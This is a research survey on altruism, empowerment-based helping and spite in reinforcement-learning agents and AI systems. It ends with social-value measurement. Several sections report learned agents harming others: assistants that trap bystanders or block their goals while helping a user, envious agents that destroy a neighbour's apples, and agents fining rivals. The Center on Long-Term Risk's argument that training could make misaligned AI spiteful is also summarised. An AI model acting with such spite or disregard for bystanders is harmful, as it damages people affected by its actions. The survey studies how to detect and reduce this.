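The table gives results for groups of five agents in Clean Up, where somebody has to clean a river so that apples can grow. Each row averages eight training runs. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which falls towards zero if anyone is left with nothing. (The researchers add 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtract it afterwards, so a single zero doesn't wipe out the whole figure.)

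| Agents | Source of others' rewards | Total apples | Poorest agent's apples | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolent, term in the reward | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent, term in the reward | Own model | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Benevolent, term in the learning update | Own model | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity averse | True rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
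| Inequity averse, with look-ahead | Own model | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards gathered the most, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents in the last row gathered about 12 per cent less, and each ate about a fifth of the apples. Their two poorest did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40 per cent.

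Where agents did better without seeing one another's rewards, much of the difference must come from other parts of the design. An apple is worth the same to every agent in this experiment, so an accurate model should reproduce the true rewards, and the estimates correlated with them at 0.98 or more. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled the total for self-referenced, inequity-averse agents, and the inequity-averse agents with true rewards in the table did not have it. The third row also shows that benevolent agents can use their own model and still leave one agent with nothing.

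Group size complicates the comparison further. With three agents, inequity aversion produced 820 apples when agents used true rewards and 664 when they used their own models. With seven, it produced 345 with true rewards and 1,069 with the agents' own models, even without the look-ahead. The researchers suggest that true rewards make every gap between agents look sharper, but they haven't tested this. The experiment supports the claim that agents can maintain a public good without seeing one another's rewards more strongly than the claim that withholding those rewards makes them fairer.

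In a simpler game, Escape Room, three of five agents have to pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 points each. Selfish agents never learn to pull it. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion and the look-ahead reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever and lost points in every episode.

The researchers then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated past returns, so that it valued its own gains less when it had been ahead. In one version, the poorest agent went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining about 1.3, while the total fell to about 13. The agents now shared the lever but had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled at the first step about 35 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled together only 18 per cent of the time.

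### When the agent's own model isn't enough

Self-reference did worse in Commons Harvest, where agents have to leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. Selfish agents gathered 211 apples, benevolent agents using their own reward models gathered 416, and benevolent agents given the true rewards gathered 657. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the reward model, which has to learn the value of an apple from images while a 50-point penalty dominates its training.

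Most of the extra apples went to one agent, which ate about 560 of the 657. Nash welfare was therefore only 6 with true rewards, compared with 36 for the self-referenced agents. However, control agents that ignored one another and only rescaled their own rewards scored 42, so a high Nash welfare in this game doesn't show that agents care about one another.

In another test, each agent saw only the 15-by-15 area around it. The inequity-averse agents that had done well in Clean Up now gathered nothing unless they also had a memory. Their reward estimates were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead failed because an agent learns to value positions from its own view of the map, and another agent's view may show a part of the map that the first agent has never seen from that position. Without the look-ahead, the self-referenced agents gathered 111 apples. Agents with true rewards gathered 573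 without the look-ahead and none with it. The benevolent agents that used their own models in the learning update still gathered about 1,280.

Estimating another agent's reward is harder when agents value things differently. Suppose an apple is worth $v_i$ to agent $i$ and $v_j$ to agent $j$. If agent $i$ estimates agent $j$'s reward as $v_i$ per apple, a weight of $w$ on the estimate amounts to a weight of $w\,v_i/v_j$ on agent $j$'s true reward. When $v_i = 1$ and $v_j = 2$, agent $i$ gives agent $j$'s reward half the intended weight, and agent $j$, estimating in the same way, gives agent $i$'s reward twice the intended weight. An inequity-averse agent will be satisfied when both have eaten the same number of apples, even though one has received twice as much reward.

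The researchers tried this in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents. Those two ate about as many apples as the others and earned about twice as much. But the same happened when agents could see the true rewards, so the test doesn't show that self-reference did harm. The test was also mild, because apples still rewarded every agent. Psychologists have found that people also tend to assume others share their preferences, and that they adjust too little when they try to take another person's perspective.

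### Earlier empathic agents

Before these experiments, *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) described an agent that tries to maximise $r_1 + r_2$ without receiving $r_2$, so it has to explore to find out which actions suit the other agent. The other agent earned almost as much as when the first agent received $r_2$ directly.

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an agent imagines swapping places with another and uses its own past experience to estimate the value of the other's position. A "selfishness" setting determines how much the agent's own value counts. At 1 it is an ordinary selfish learner, and at 0 it cares only about its estimate of the other's reward.

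*EMOTE* (2023) relaxes the assumption that both agents like the same things. The learner imagines a situation in which it would act as the other agent just did, and uses its own value for that situation as an estimate of the other agent's. For example, an apple-eater that sees another agent walk towards a pear could treat the pear as an apple. The learner can therefore infer from the other agent's behaviour some of the tastes that it couldn't infer from its own experience.

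In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), the agent judges another agent's position using value functions it learned from randomly generated rewards instead of its own task. A position scores well if it would be useful for many arbitrary goals, so the score is close to a measure of how many options the other agent has.

### Widening the other's choices

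Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to increase another agent's options directly. They call the other agent the leader. Their simplest measure, discrete choice, is the number of states the leader could be in after $n$ steps. A second measure, entropic choice, also takes account of how likely each state is:

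$$EC^n(s)=-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,\log_2 P(s'\mid s)$$

Here $P(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that the leader will be in state $s'$ after $n$ steps. The helper maximises the discounted sum of the leader's choice over time.

Suppose a leader wandering around a closed room is equally likely to end up on any of four squares. Its entropic choice is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If the helper opens a door and eight squares become equally likely, the leader's choice rises to 3 bits. The helper gains 1 bit by opening the door, whether or not it knows that the leader wants an apple on the other side.

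Empowerment is an older measure, from 2005, of how much an agent's actions affect its future. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next $n$ actions, $A$, and the state that follows, $S$:

$$\mathfrak E(s)=\max_{p(A)}\big[H(S\mid s)-H(S\mid A,s)\big]$$

The first term is the variety in the agent's future, measured as entropy. The second is the variety that would remain if we knew the agent's actions. Subtracting it leaves only the variety that the agent controls. If a moving floor carried the leader to one of the eight squares at random, its entropic choice would still be 3 bits, but its empowerment would be zero.

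The maximum is hard to compute, so *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses *effective* empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the person's average reward. But the proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals are much more concentrated, because people don't care about many details of the world around them.

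Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in two small grid worlds. In the first, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Only helpers that looked far enough ahead did this. In the second, the door was already open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few next moves in a dead end. Far-sighted helpers stayed out of the way.

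An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), approximates empowerment by how widely random walks spread out. Franzmeyer and colleagues report results for AvE at horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 steps, where it also blocked the corridor. A helper rewarded whenever the leader got the apple succeeded every time.

The results were better in two larger games. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper was about as useful as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, which makes it easier to learn from than an occasional catch.

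In both games, however, the helpers used a simplified measure, the entropy of the leader's next action, which the researchers calculated from the leader's actual policy. The helpers didn't need to know the leader's goal, but a helper outside a simulation would have to estimate that policy. The measure also falls when the leader clearly prefers one move. A leader equally likely to make any of four moves scores 2 bits, while one that makes a single move 97 per cent of the time scores about 0.2. A helper could therefore raise its score by keeping the leader undecided.

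### An assistant that leaves decisions to people

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to an assistant that suggests code as someone types. Predictable code gives the programmer little influence over what comes next, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. To choose training examples, they took the longest continuation of a piece of code whose probability under a language model met a set threshold. The threshold was 1/16 for the assistant in their user study.

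Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model. The untrained version's suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Fourteen people said they would enjoy using the trained version more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained version's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained version's, and they later deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained version.

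The study is small, and it used competition problems, which differ from everyday programming. The training rule is also only loosely connected to empowerment. It measures how predictable the next piece of code is, which gives a rough upper limit on the influence the programmer would have by writing it. The results are more direct evidence that assistants should stop where the text becomes hard to predict than that they should maximise empowerment in general.

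### Options nobody wants

A helper that maximises empowerment may give a person control over things that don't matter. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with an example. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and a robot can choose between two policies.

Under the first policy, the robot blocks all four goals but lets the person play with a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight options. Three steps therefore allow $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second policy, the robot freezes the switches and leaves the goals open. The person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$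 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the first policy, and adding switches or time would widen the gap in empowerment.

The problem also occurs in more ordinary cases than this one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was something a person might want. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by how attainable the goals were, and the two rankings were only moderately similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

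Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting attainable goals instead. A person's power is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $C(g)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. They suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2, which favours reliable options. Two certain goals give 1 bit of power, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give $\log_2(4\times 0.25)$, or 0. In the example with the switches, the helpful policy makes four goals attainable and the board makes none, so the robot would choose to help.

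This repair depends on the list of goals. If the list included every pattern of the seven switches, the person could reach 64 patterns in three steps, and the board would score 6 bits against about 2.3 for the helpful policy. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, but a single goal can cover many states, so somebody still has to decide which differences between states matter. They suggest taking the list from what language models have learned about human goals. The robot would then need some idea of what people tend to want, but not what a particular person wants.

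Suppose a helper likes apples and its partner wants a pear. The helper can open one of three gates, which lead to an apple orchard, a small garden with a pear tree and a large empty yard. It opens the orchard if it judges by its own rewards and the yard if it maximises the partner's options, so neither approach leads it to open the garden.

Opening the yard is at least harmless here. A helper that projects its own tastes can do damage without its estimates showing any problem, like the agent in the first section that cleared pears out of its partner's path. Widening choices is therefore safer when the helper knows little about its partner. But once the partner has settled on a goal, more options may not help, and reaching the goal may even leave it with fewer, as in the dead-end corridor. If the two agents are alike, the helper's own tastes are a much better guide. *Self-Referenced Social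 Preferences* suggests that an agent could start with its own tastes and correct them as it watches its partner, which would bring back some of the work of inverse planning.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

Giving one person more options, even useful ones, may harm someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with movable boxes. The assistant either maximised the user's effective empowerment or inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random, with 100 random layouts for each row.

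| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures count any loss of control, however small, so they show how often bystanders lost control but not how much they lost. In one case, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. A social weight of 0 on the bystander is enough to cause this behaviour, without any spite.

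When the assistant could freeze people, the version that inferred the user's goal did far more harm to the bystander than the version that estimated the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring version treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's task. The empowerment version assumed that the bystander would move at random, so its estimates already allowed for those movements and it had less reason to stop them.

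The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. This is the basic formula with $w = 1$ and empowerment in place of reward. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the others, but the user earned less.

A simple sum also doesn't distinguish between two people with 2 bits of power each and one person with 4 bits and another with none. Heitzig and Potham's formula for a group does:

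$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. With $\xi = 1$, the equal pair scores 1 and the unequal pair about −0.09. No amount of extra power for the stronger person would raise the unequal pair's score above 0, so the assistant would have to help the weaker one. Heitzig and Potham derive this behaviour from their formula and a set of stylised situations, and leave tests with learning agents to a companion paper.

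## When do agents hinder or harm each other, and why?

Yang and colleagues' assistants hindered bystanders only in the course of helping someone else. An agent may also harm another to change the other's behaviour (punishment) or because it wants the other to do badly (spite). An onlooker may see the same blocked path in each case, but the harm stops under different conditions. An agent that hinders another as a means to its own goal stops when this no longer helps it. A punisher stops when the target can't learn from the punishment. A spiteful agent stops only when harming the other reduces its own reward too much.

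### A test for spite

Suppose an act costs an agent $c$ and takes $h$ from another agent. If the first agent has a negative social weight $w$, the act changes its social reward by $|w|h - c$. A spiteful agent therefore acts whenever

$$|w|\,h > c$$

even if nothing else follows. A selfish agent would pay nothing in that case.

The condition that nothing else follows is essential, because selfish agents can satisfy the same inequality. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani, 2024) uses the inequality with a "stake" in place of the social weight. The stake is what an agent can expect to gain or lose later for each point another agent gains now. If an agent's stake in a rival is −0.3, it can expect to gain 1.2 points later by making the rival lose 4 now. It would therefore give up 1 point to do so even if it didn't care about the rival's reward.

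The agent may also be wrong about its stake. Suppose 70 per cent of a group are potential allies, with a stake of 0.5, and the rest are rivals, with a stake of −0.5. An agent's average stake in the group is 0.2, so it has no reason to harm a random member. If it believes that only 20 per cent are allies, it estimates the average at −0.3 and attacks members who would have benefited it. Judging members one by one helps only if the agent accounts for its own errors. If its judgements are right less than 70 per cent of the time, most of the members it takes for rivals will be allies, so it should attack nobody.

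In a game called Coins, agents harm each other without putting any negative weight on each other's reward. Each of the two players has a colour, and both can collect coins of either colour. Any coin gives 1 point to the player who takes it, but taking one in the partner's colour also takes 2 points from the partner. An agent avoids its partner's coins only if the weight it puts on its partner's reward is above 1/2. The selfish agents trained in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) never learned to avoid them. The two agents' combined score stayed around zero, as we would expect if they ignored colour, since a coin adds 1 to the total if it matches the colour of the player who takes it and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. Spiteful agents would have gone for their partner's coins first and tended to push the total below zero.

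People who played with these agents found them much less warm than prosocial ones. They also preferred a selfish agent that made half its moves at random to one that made no random moves, presumably because the partly random agent took fewer of their coins.

Hughes and colleagues built a game that comes close to isolating spite. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and the left-hand room has twice as many apples. The right-hand agent can press a button that removes all the apples its neighbour hasn't yet eaten. It gains no apples, and its neighbour has no way to respond, so neither self-interest nor deterrence gives it a reason to press. Selfish agents didn't press the button, but agents with a strong aversion to having less than others did.

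The same aversion produced the fines in Commons Harvest. They worked as punishment, because other agents learned to hold back, but the reward behind them was spiteful. An agent loses 1 point when it fines another, which loses 50, so any weight below −0.02 on the other's reward makes fining worthwhile. At the level of envy that gave Hughes and colleagues their best results, an agent gains by fining another that is just one apple ahead, even if this deters nobody. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the fines still fell mostly on agents that ate too much because keeping away from the agent that imposes fines may mean leaving apples uneaten, and because agents that can fine avoid provoking one another.

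Punishment can make a group better off if it changes behaviour. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) models players who cooperate conditionally and punish defectors. These punishers can coexist with defectors if they start out common enough. When the two coexist, a harsher penalty raises both the share of punishers and the average payoff. A purely spiteful agent has no reason to prefer a penalty that changes behaviour, and may prefer one that continues indefinitely.

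Aggression alone doesn't show which of these motives an agent has. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes learning agents arranged in networks with tight alliances. Agents outside an alliance competed harder and gathered more resources, which suggests that they were aggressive in order to get resources. But inside the alliances, one or two agents were typically about three times as aggressive as their allies.

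### Rewarding relative success

A designer can create spite without intending to, by rewarding agents for doing better than others. Suppose each of $n$ agents receives its own reward minus the average of the others':

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$$

If we add up these social rewards, each $r_i$ is added once in full and subtracted $n-1$ times with weight $1/(n-1)$. The total is always zero, so this formula makes any game zero-sum.

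When an agent's social reward is its own reward minus the average of the others' rewards, helping is penalised. If one of five agents gives up 1 point to give each of the others 3, the group's environment reward rises by 11. The helper's social reward falls by 4, because it loses a point and the others' average rises by 3. Each of the others gains 1 in social reward, so the total is still zero. Since the total is always zero, no outcome can be better for the group than any other by this measure, and helping always lowers the helper's social reward.

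The formula gives every agent a weight of $-1/(n-1)$ on each of the others, which is −1 with two agents and −1/4 with five. Spite is therefore weaker in larger groups, but an act can still be worthwhile if it harms another agent much more than the one doing it. The fine in Commons Harvest would be worthwhile in any group of up to 50 agents, even if it deterred no one.

Selecting only the top scorer has a similar effect, but the harm is more targeted. If one agent has 10 points and another has 9, the second can win by giving up 1 point to reduce the leader's score by 3. It gains nothing by harming an agent in last place.

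### Spite in evolution

Natural selection also rewards relative success when there is room for only so many offspring. Biologists call an act spiteful if it lowers the lifetime reproductive success, or fitness, of both the actor and the recipient. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours an act when

$$-C + RB > 0$$

where $C$ is the cost to the actor, $B$ the benefit to the recipient and $R$ their genetic relatedness. Harm makes $B$ negative, so a costly harmful act can spread only if $R$ is negative too, meaning that the recipient is less closely related to the actor than average. This is Hamiltonian spite. In Wilsonian spite, the harm benefits a third party that is related to the actor.

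Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, combine these accounts in one calculation. When an actor harms some individuals, others face less competition. Let $Q_1$ be the actor's genetic similarity to those it harms and $Q_2$ its similarity to those who benefit. The relatedness in Hamilton's rule is then

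$$R = \frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{1 - Q_2}$$

If $Q_1$ is 0.25 and $Q_2$ is 0.5, $R$ is −0.5, and selection favours giving up 1 unit of fitness to destroy more than 2. The actor must be able to direct the harm at less related individuals. If it harms others at random, $Q_1$ equals $Q_2$, $R$ is zero and spite can't evolve.

Earlier biologists thought that indiscriminate spite could evolve in small populations. In a population of $N$, if relatedness is measured against the whole population, including the actor, everyone else has a relatedness of $-1/(N-1)$ to the actor. This equals the weight that relative reward produces. But Patel and colleagues point out that the actor's own offspring also benefit from the reduced competition. With this benefit counted, the actor gains overall, so the behaviour is selfish. Their example is an animal that holds a larger territory than it needs. Biologists had explained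 this as spiteful exclusion of others, but the model predicts the same territory size from the owner's interests alone.

Even true evolutionary spite needn't involve a spiteful motive. It spreads because it benefits the spiteful individual's relatives, whereas to test whether an agent harms others as an end in itself, we check whether it would still do so if nobody benefited.

### Spite in the ultimatum game

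Two recent models use a simplified ultimatum game in which players make high or low offers and demand high or low shares. In both, a low offer combined with a high demand counts as spite, because it tends to leave both players with nothing.

*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) models players who each act once as proposer and once as responder, and strategies spread when they earn more. Offers and demands are based on a high share of 0.5 or a low share of 0.1. Some players are prejudiced, and adjust these shares by $e$, the strength of their prejudice. They offer more to other prejudiced players and demand less from them, but treat everyone else worse.

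Spite was rare when prejudice ($e$) was weak, then jumped to about half of a large population once $e$ passed 0.2. The payoffs explain this jump. When two prejudiced players with the spiteful strategy meet, each offers $0.1 + e$ and demands $0.5 - e$, so they can reach a deal only if $e$ is at least 0.2. At $e = 0.25$, a spiteful player offers 0.35 to a fair-minded but prejudiced player, which accepts because it demands only 0.25. The spiteful player also accepts the other's offer of 0.5, so it earns 1.15 in total while the other earns 0.85.

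Above the threshold, almost the whole population is prejudiced, and prejudiced players hardly ever refuse one another's offers, so the spiteful strategy doesn't lower a player's payoff among them. Prejudiced players who make low offers and low demands earn exactly as much from other prejudiced players as those labelled spiteful do, which would explain why the spiteful share settles near a half. When Patra and colleagues tried a version with hostility to outsiders but no favour to insiders, the sharp rise disappeared. The model is better evidence that favouring one's own group can protect hostile strategies than that a taste for harm can evolve.

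*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) connects refusals with fair offers. A proposer owns a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and needs the responder's help to harvest it. Each deal depletes the resource, and each refusal gives it time to recover. If it grows back quickly, fair deals are common and spite is rare. If it grows back slowly, it recovers only after a refusal, and the players can fall into a cycle of failing to agree while it is depleted and sharing it equally once it has recovered.

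Refusing can increase the players' average harvest here because it lets the resource recover. Suppose a depleted resource yields a fraction $n$ of the full harvest. Players who alternate between refusing and sharing equally each average 0.25 of a full harvest per round, while players who always share a depleted resource equally average $0.5n$. Refusing therefore yields more if $n$ is below a half and the players expect to keep meeting. Spite might be unnecessary in a model where the owner could simply wait.

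### Copying spiteful neighbours

Spite can also spread because agents copy whoever seems to be doing well. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) simulated 50 agents, each of which chose another to visit in every round. Two social agents earn 1 point each when they meet. A spiteful agent gives up $c$ points to reduce its partner's score by $b$, where $b + c = 1$. It therefore earns $b$ from a meeting with a social agent and leaves that agent with $c$, while two spiteful agents earn nothing. Whichever type of partner it meets, an agent earns less from that meeting by being spiteful than by being social.

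Agents learned to visit those they had earned most from, so everyone sought out social agents and avoided spiteful ones. This protected the spiteful agents from each other. With $b = 0.8$, a spiteful agent that meets only social ones averages 0.8 per meeting, while a social agent averages less if more than a quarter of its meetings are with spiteful agents. Agents sometimes copied others with a higher average, and when the harm was large enough compared with its cost, the whole population became spiteful, leaving nobody to exploit. In a simplified version, a single spiteful agent can take over if the harm is more than three times the cost.

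The result depends on what agents copy. Social agents had more visitors, and spite died out when agents compared total payoffs instead of averages. Spite also failed to take over when agents forgot past partners very slowly, because they kept visiting former friends that had turned spiteful.

### Could training select for spite?

These models suggest ways spite could arise without anyone choosing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* applies similar reasoning to AI systems. The Center, which researches how AI could cause large-scale suffering, counts an agent as spiteful if it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences" under at least some conditions. This definition includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups, but not punishment used only as a deterrent.

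One concern is that spite makes conflict seem less harmful to the spiteful agent. If each side would lose 2 points in a fight, an agent that gives the other's points a weight of −1/2 counts the other's loss as a gain of 1, so its net loss is only 1. Spite also makes winning more attractive, because the loser has less. The Center focuses on preferences because agents tend to preserve them, so a small change during training might have a lasting effect even if developers fail to align the system with their intentions. It describes four ways training might produce spite.

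**Commitment.** A reputation for spite can make others give way. In the version of Chicken that Madhushani and colleagues used, a player that yields to one that stands firm gets 2 points and the other gets 5. If neither yields, both get nothing. An agent with a weight below −0.4 prefers to stand firm whatever the other does. A selfish partner that knows this will yield, so the spiteful agent earns 5 points from the environment, and training on those points could favour spite. In their experiment, the selfish newcomer did learn to yield to agents that stood firm. But Madhushani and colleagues had fixed those agents' preferences in advance, and the most competitive agent had a weight of only about −0.27. They did not show that training on environment rewards makes an agent spiteful. Two agents with weights below −0.4 would also get nothing against each other, which limits how far the strategy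 could spread.

**Harming others can be a direct route to reward.** If training selects the agent with the highest score in a group, harming rivals improves an agent's chances of being selected. This is the best supported of the four explanations, because it follows from how relative reward is calculated, and agents do learn to harm others when their rewards favour it. The clearest case is the envious agents that removed their neighbours' apples.

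Evidence from a fixed competitive weight is less clear. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with five SVO angles, from −15° to 90°, on Externality Mushrooms. This version of the game has an orange mushroom that takes 0.1 points from the eater, freezes it for 15 steps and destroys each red mushroom with a probability of 0.25. Agents with low or negative angles sometimes ate it. At −15°, each red mushroom that the other four agents lose is worth about 0.07 points to the agent, so destroying two would make up for the lost 0.1 points, though not the lost time. But a selfish agent at 0° gains nothing from the others' losses, and the results group low and negative angles together, so some agents may have eaten the orange mushrooms by mistake.

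An AI system trained to copy people, or to infer what they want, could pick up their spite. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous strangers at no cost to themselves. Most did either no harm or as much as they could, and most were consistent over time. If the people who provide an AI system's demonstrations are similar, a developer might do better to identify the spiteful ones than to look for isolated spiteful acts. Copying also spread spite in the simulated network, but those agents copied one another based on success rather than learning from human examples. Language models offer a more direct test, which the next section covers.

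**Faulty generalisation.** An agent might learn to punish for good reasons and then keep punishing when it is pointless. The Center describes agents that cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. Since no agent defects during training, the training never corrects this excessive punishment. People behave similarly. In a review that the Center cites, they took revenge on partners they would never meet again, and matched the punishment more closely to the offence than to what would deter others. The experiments with envious agents don't test this, because the agents' reward favoured harm from the start. A better test would train agents to fine others only for the sake of larger harvests, then pair them with partners that can't learn and see whether the fines continue.

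The Center's proposed remedies mostly follow from these mechanisms. Developers could score agents on absolute rather than relative performance, add some reward for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it. They could also replace zero-sum games and games like Chicken with tasks that teach the same skills, and filter spiteful examples out of human data. Some zero-sum training may be worth keeping, such as debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. It is harder to remove spite without making an agent unwilling to punish at all, since deterrence is sometimes useful. Developers would need tests that distinguish spite from a willingness to punish, and the Center says these tests still need work.

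The remedies also assume that developers can influence the preferences of a system they have failed to align. If a system's final goals grow out of dispositions it acquires early in training, the remedies work only if those dispositions survive in a predictable form. If its final goals depend only on what training rewards, the system has to adopt something close to that reward as its goal. The Center isn't confident that either will happen, but thinks some of the remedies take few enough resources to be worth pursuing.

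It also warns that reducing spite could backfire, because an AI system known to be less spiteful might be offered worse deals. In the ultimatum game, a responder who places a negative weight $w$ on the proposer's payoff rejects any share below $|w|/(1+|w|)$. If developers change the weight from −1/2 to −1/4 and the proposer knows it, the lowest offer the system will accept falls from a third of the total to a fifth.

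The Center expects this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful a system is or may have committed to their offers beforehand. It also thinks that reducing spite matters most when alignment has failed, and the system getting the worse deals would then be misaligned. On balance, it thinks the remedies are moderately more likely to help than to harm.

Spite works as a commitment only if other agents can detect it, which weakens part of the case for concern. The Center itself cites theoretical work in which selection doesn't favour such preferences when nobody can observe them. When preferences are hidden, training is less likely to produce spite as a commitment, and reducing it is safer. Visible preferences increase both the danger from spite and the risk that reducing it leads to worse deals. Relative scoring doesn't involve this trade-off, because it rewards harm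 whether or not anyone can see the motive, so it seems the best place to start reducing spite.

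## Can altruism and spite be measured from behaviour?

Any test for altruism or spite has to start from an agent's behaviour, which can have several explanations. Someone who carries another person's box may care about that person or may like carrying boxes. An observer can tell which is true only by seeing how the behaviour changes when the other person gains more or less from it.

### One choice, three explanations

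Suppose that carrying a partner's box takes 1 point of effort and gives the partner 4 points. The agent may also get a private reward $b$ from carrying, which an observer can't see. Compared with doing nothing, carrying is worth

$$b - 1 + 4w$$

This comes to 1 point for an altruist with $w = 1/2$ that gets no enjoyment from carrying, a selfish agent that gets 2 points of enjoyment from it, and a spiteful agent with $w = -1/4$ that gets 3. If they follow the softmax rule with $\beta = 2$, all three carry the box 88 per cent of the time. Watching them for longer would make the observer surer that $b + 4w = 2$, but would not reveal $b$ and $w$ separately.

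The table shows what carrying is worth to each agent when the circumstances change.

| Situation | w = 1/2, b = 0 | w = 0, b = 2 | w = −1/4, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner gains 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent is alone and nobody gains | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| A different partner gains 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Any two rows are enough to work out both $w$ and $b$. But an observer sees choices, not values, and how strongly choices respond also depends on $\beta$. If one agent is half as altruistic as another but twice as consistent, both react equally to a change in their partner's gain. The observer therefore also needs to see how the agent responds to a known change in its own reward, such as an extra point for carrying.

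The agent may also carry the box because it expects a favour in return. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem by using tasks in which the other person makes no decisions.

### The dictator game and the SVO slider

The dictator game is the simplest such task, but it gives a poor estimate of a fixed weight. A person with a fixed weight would give either everything or nothing, yet *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people gave about 28 per cent on average. The estimate improves if the task varies $m$, the number of points the other person receives for each point given up. Giving is worthwhile when $w > 1/m$, so someone who gives at $m = 3$ but not at $m = 2$ has a weight between 1/3 and 1/2.

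The SVO slider measure, published in 2011, asks for six choices, each from a list of nine ways to allocate points. In one item the options run from 50 points for oneself and 100 for the other to 85 and 15. In another, one's own points stay at 85 while the other's range from 85 to 15, so the choice shows directly whether someone wants the other person to have more or less. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, give all six items and the scoring formula:

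$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar c_{\text{other}} - 50}{\bar c_{\text{self}} - 50}\right)$$

Here $\bar c_{\text{self}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{other}}$ are the average points the person gave to themselves and to the other. The formula subtracts 50 because the ends of the scales lie roughly on a circle centred on 50 points for each side. Angles above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as cooperative, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. As before, the social weight is $\tan\theta$.

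We can test how well this recovers a known weight by working out what an agent with that fixed weight would choose on each item if it made no mistakes.

| True weight | Slider angle | Weight computed from the angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | −16° | −0.29 | Competitive |
| −0.4 to 0 | −8° | −0.14 | Individualistic |
| 0 to 0.36 | 8° | 0.14 | Individualistic |
| 0.5 to 0.92 | 37° | 0.76 | Cooperative |
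| 1.1 to 2 | 53° | 1.32 | Cooperative |
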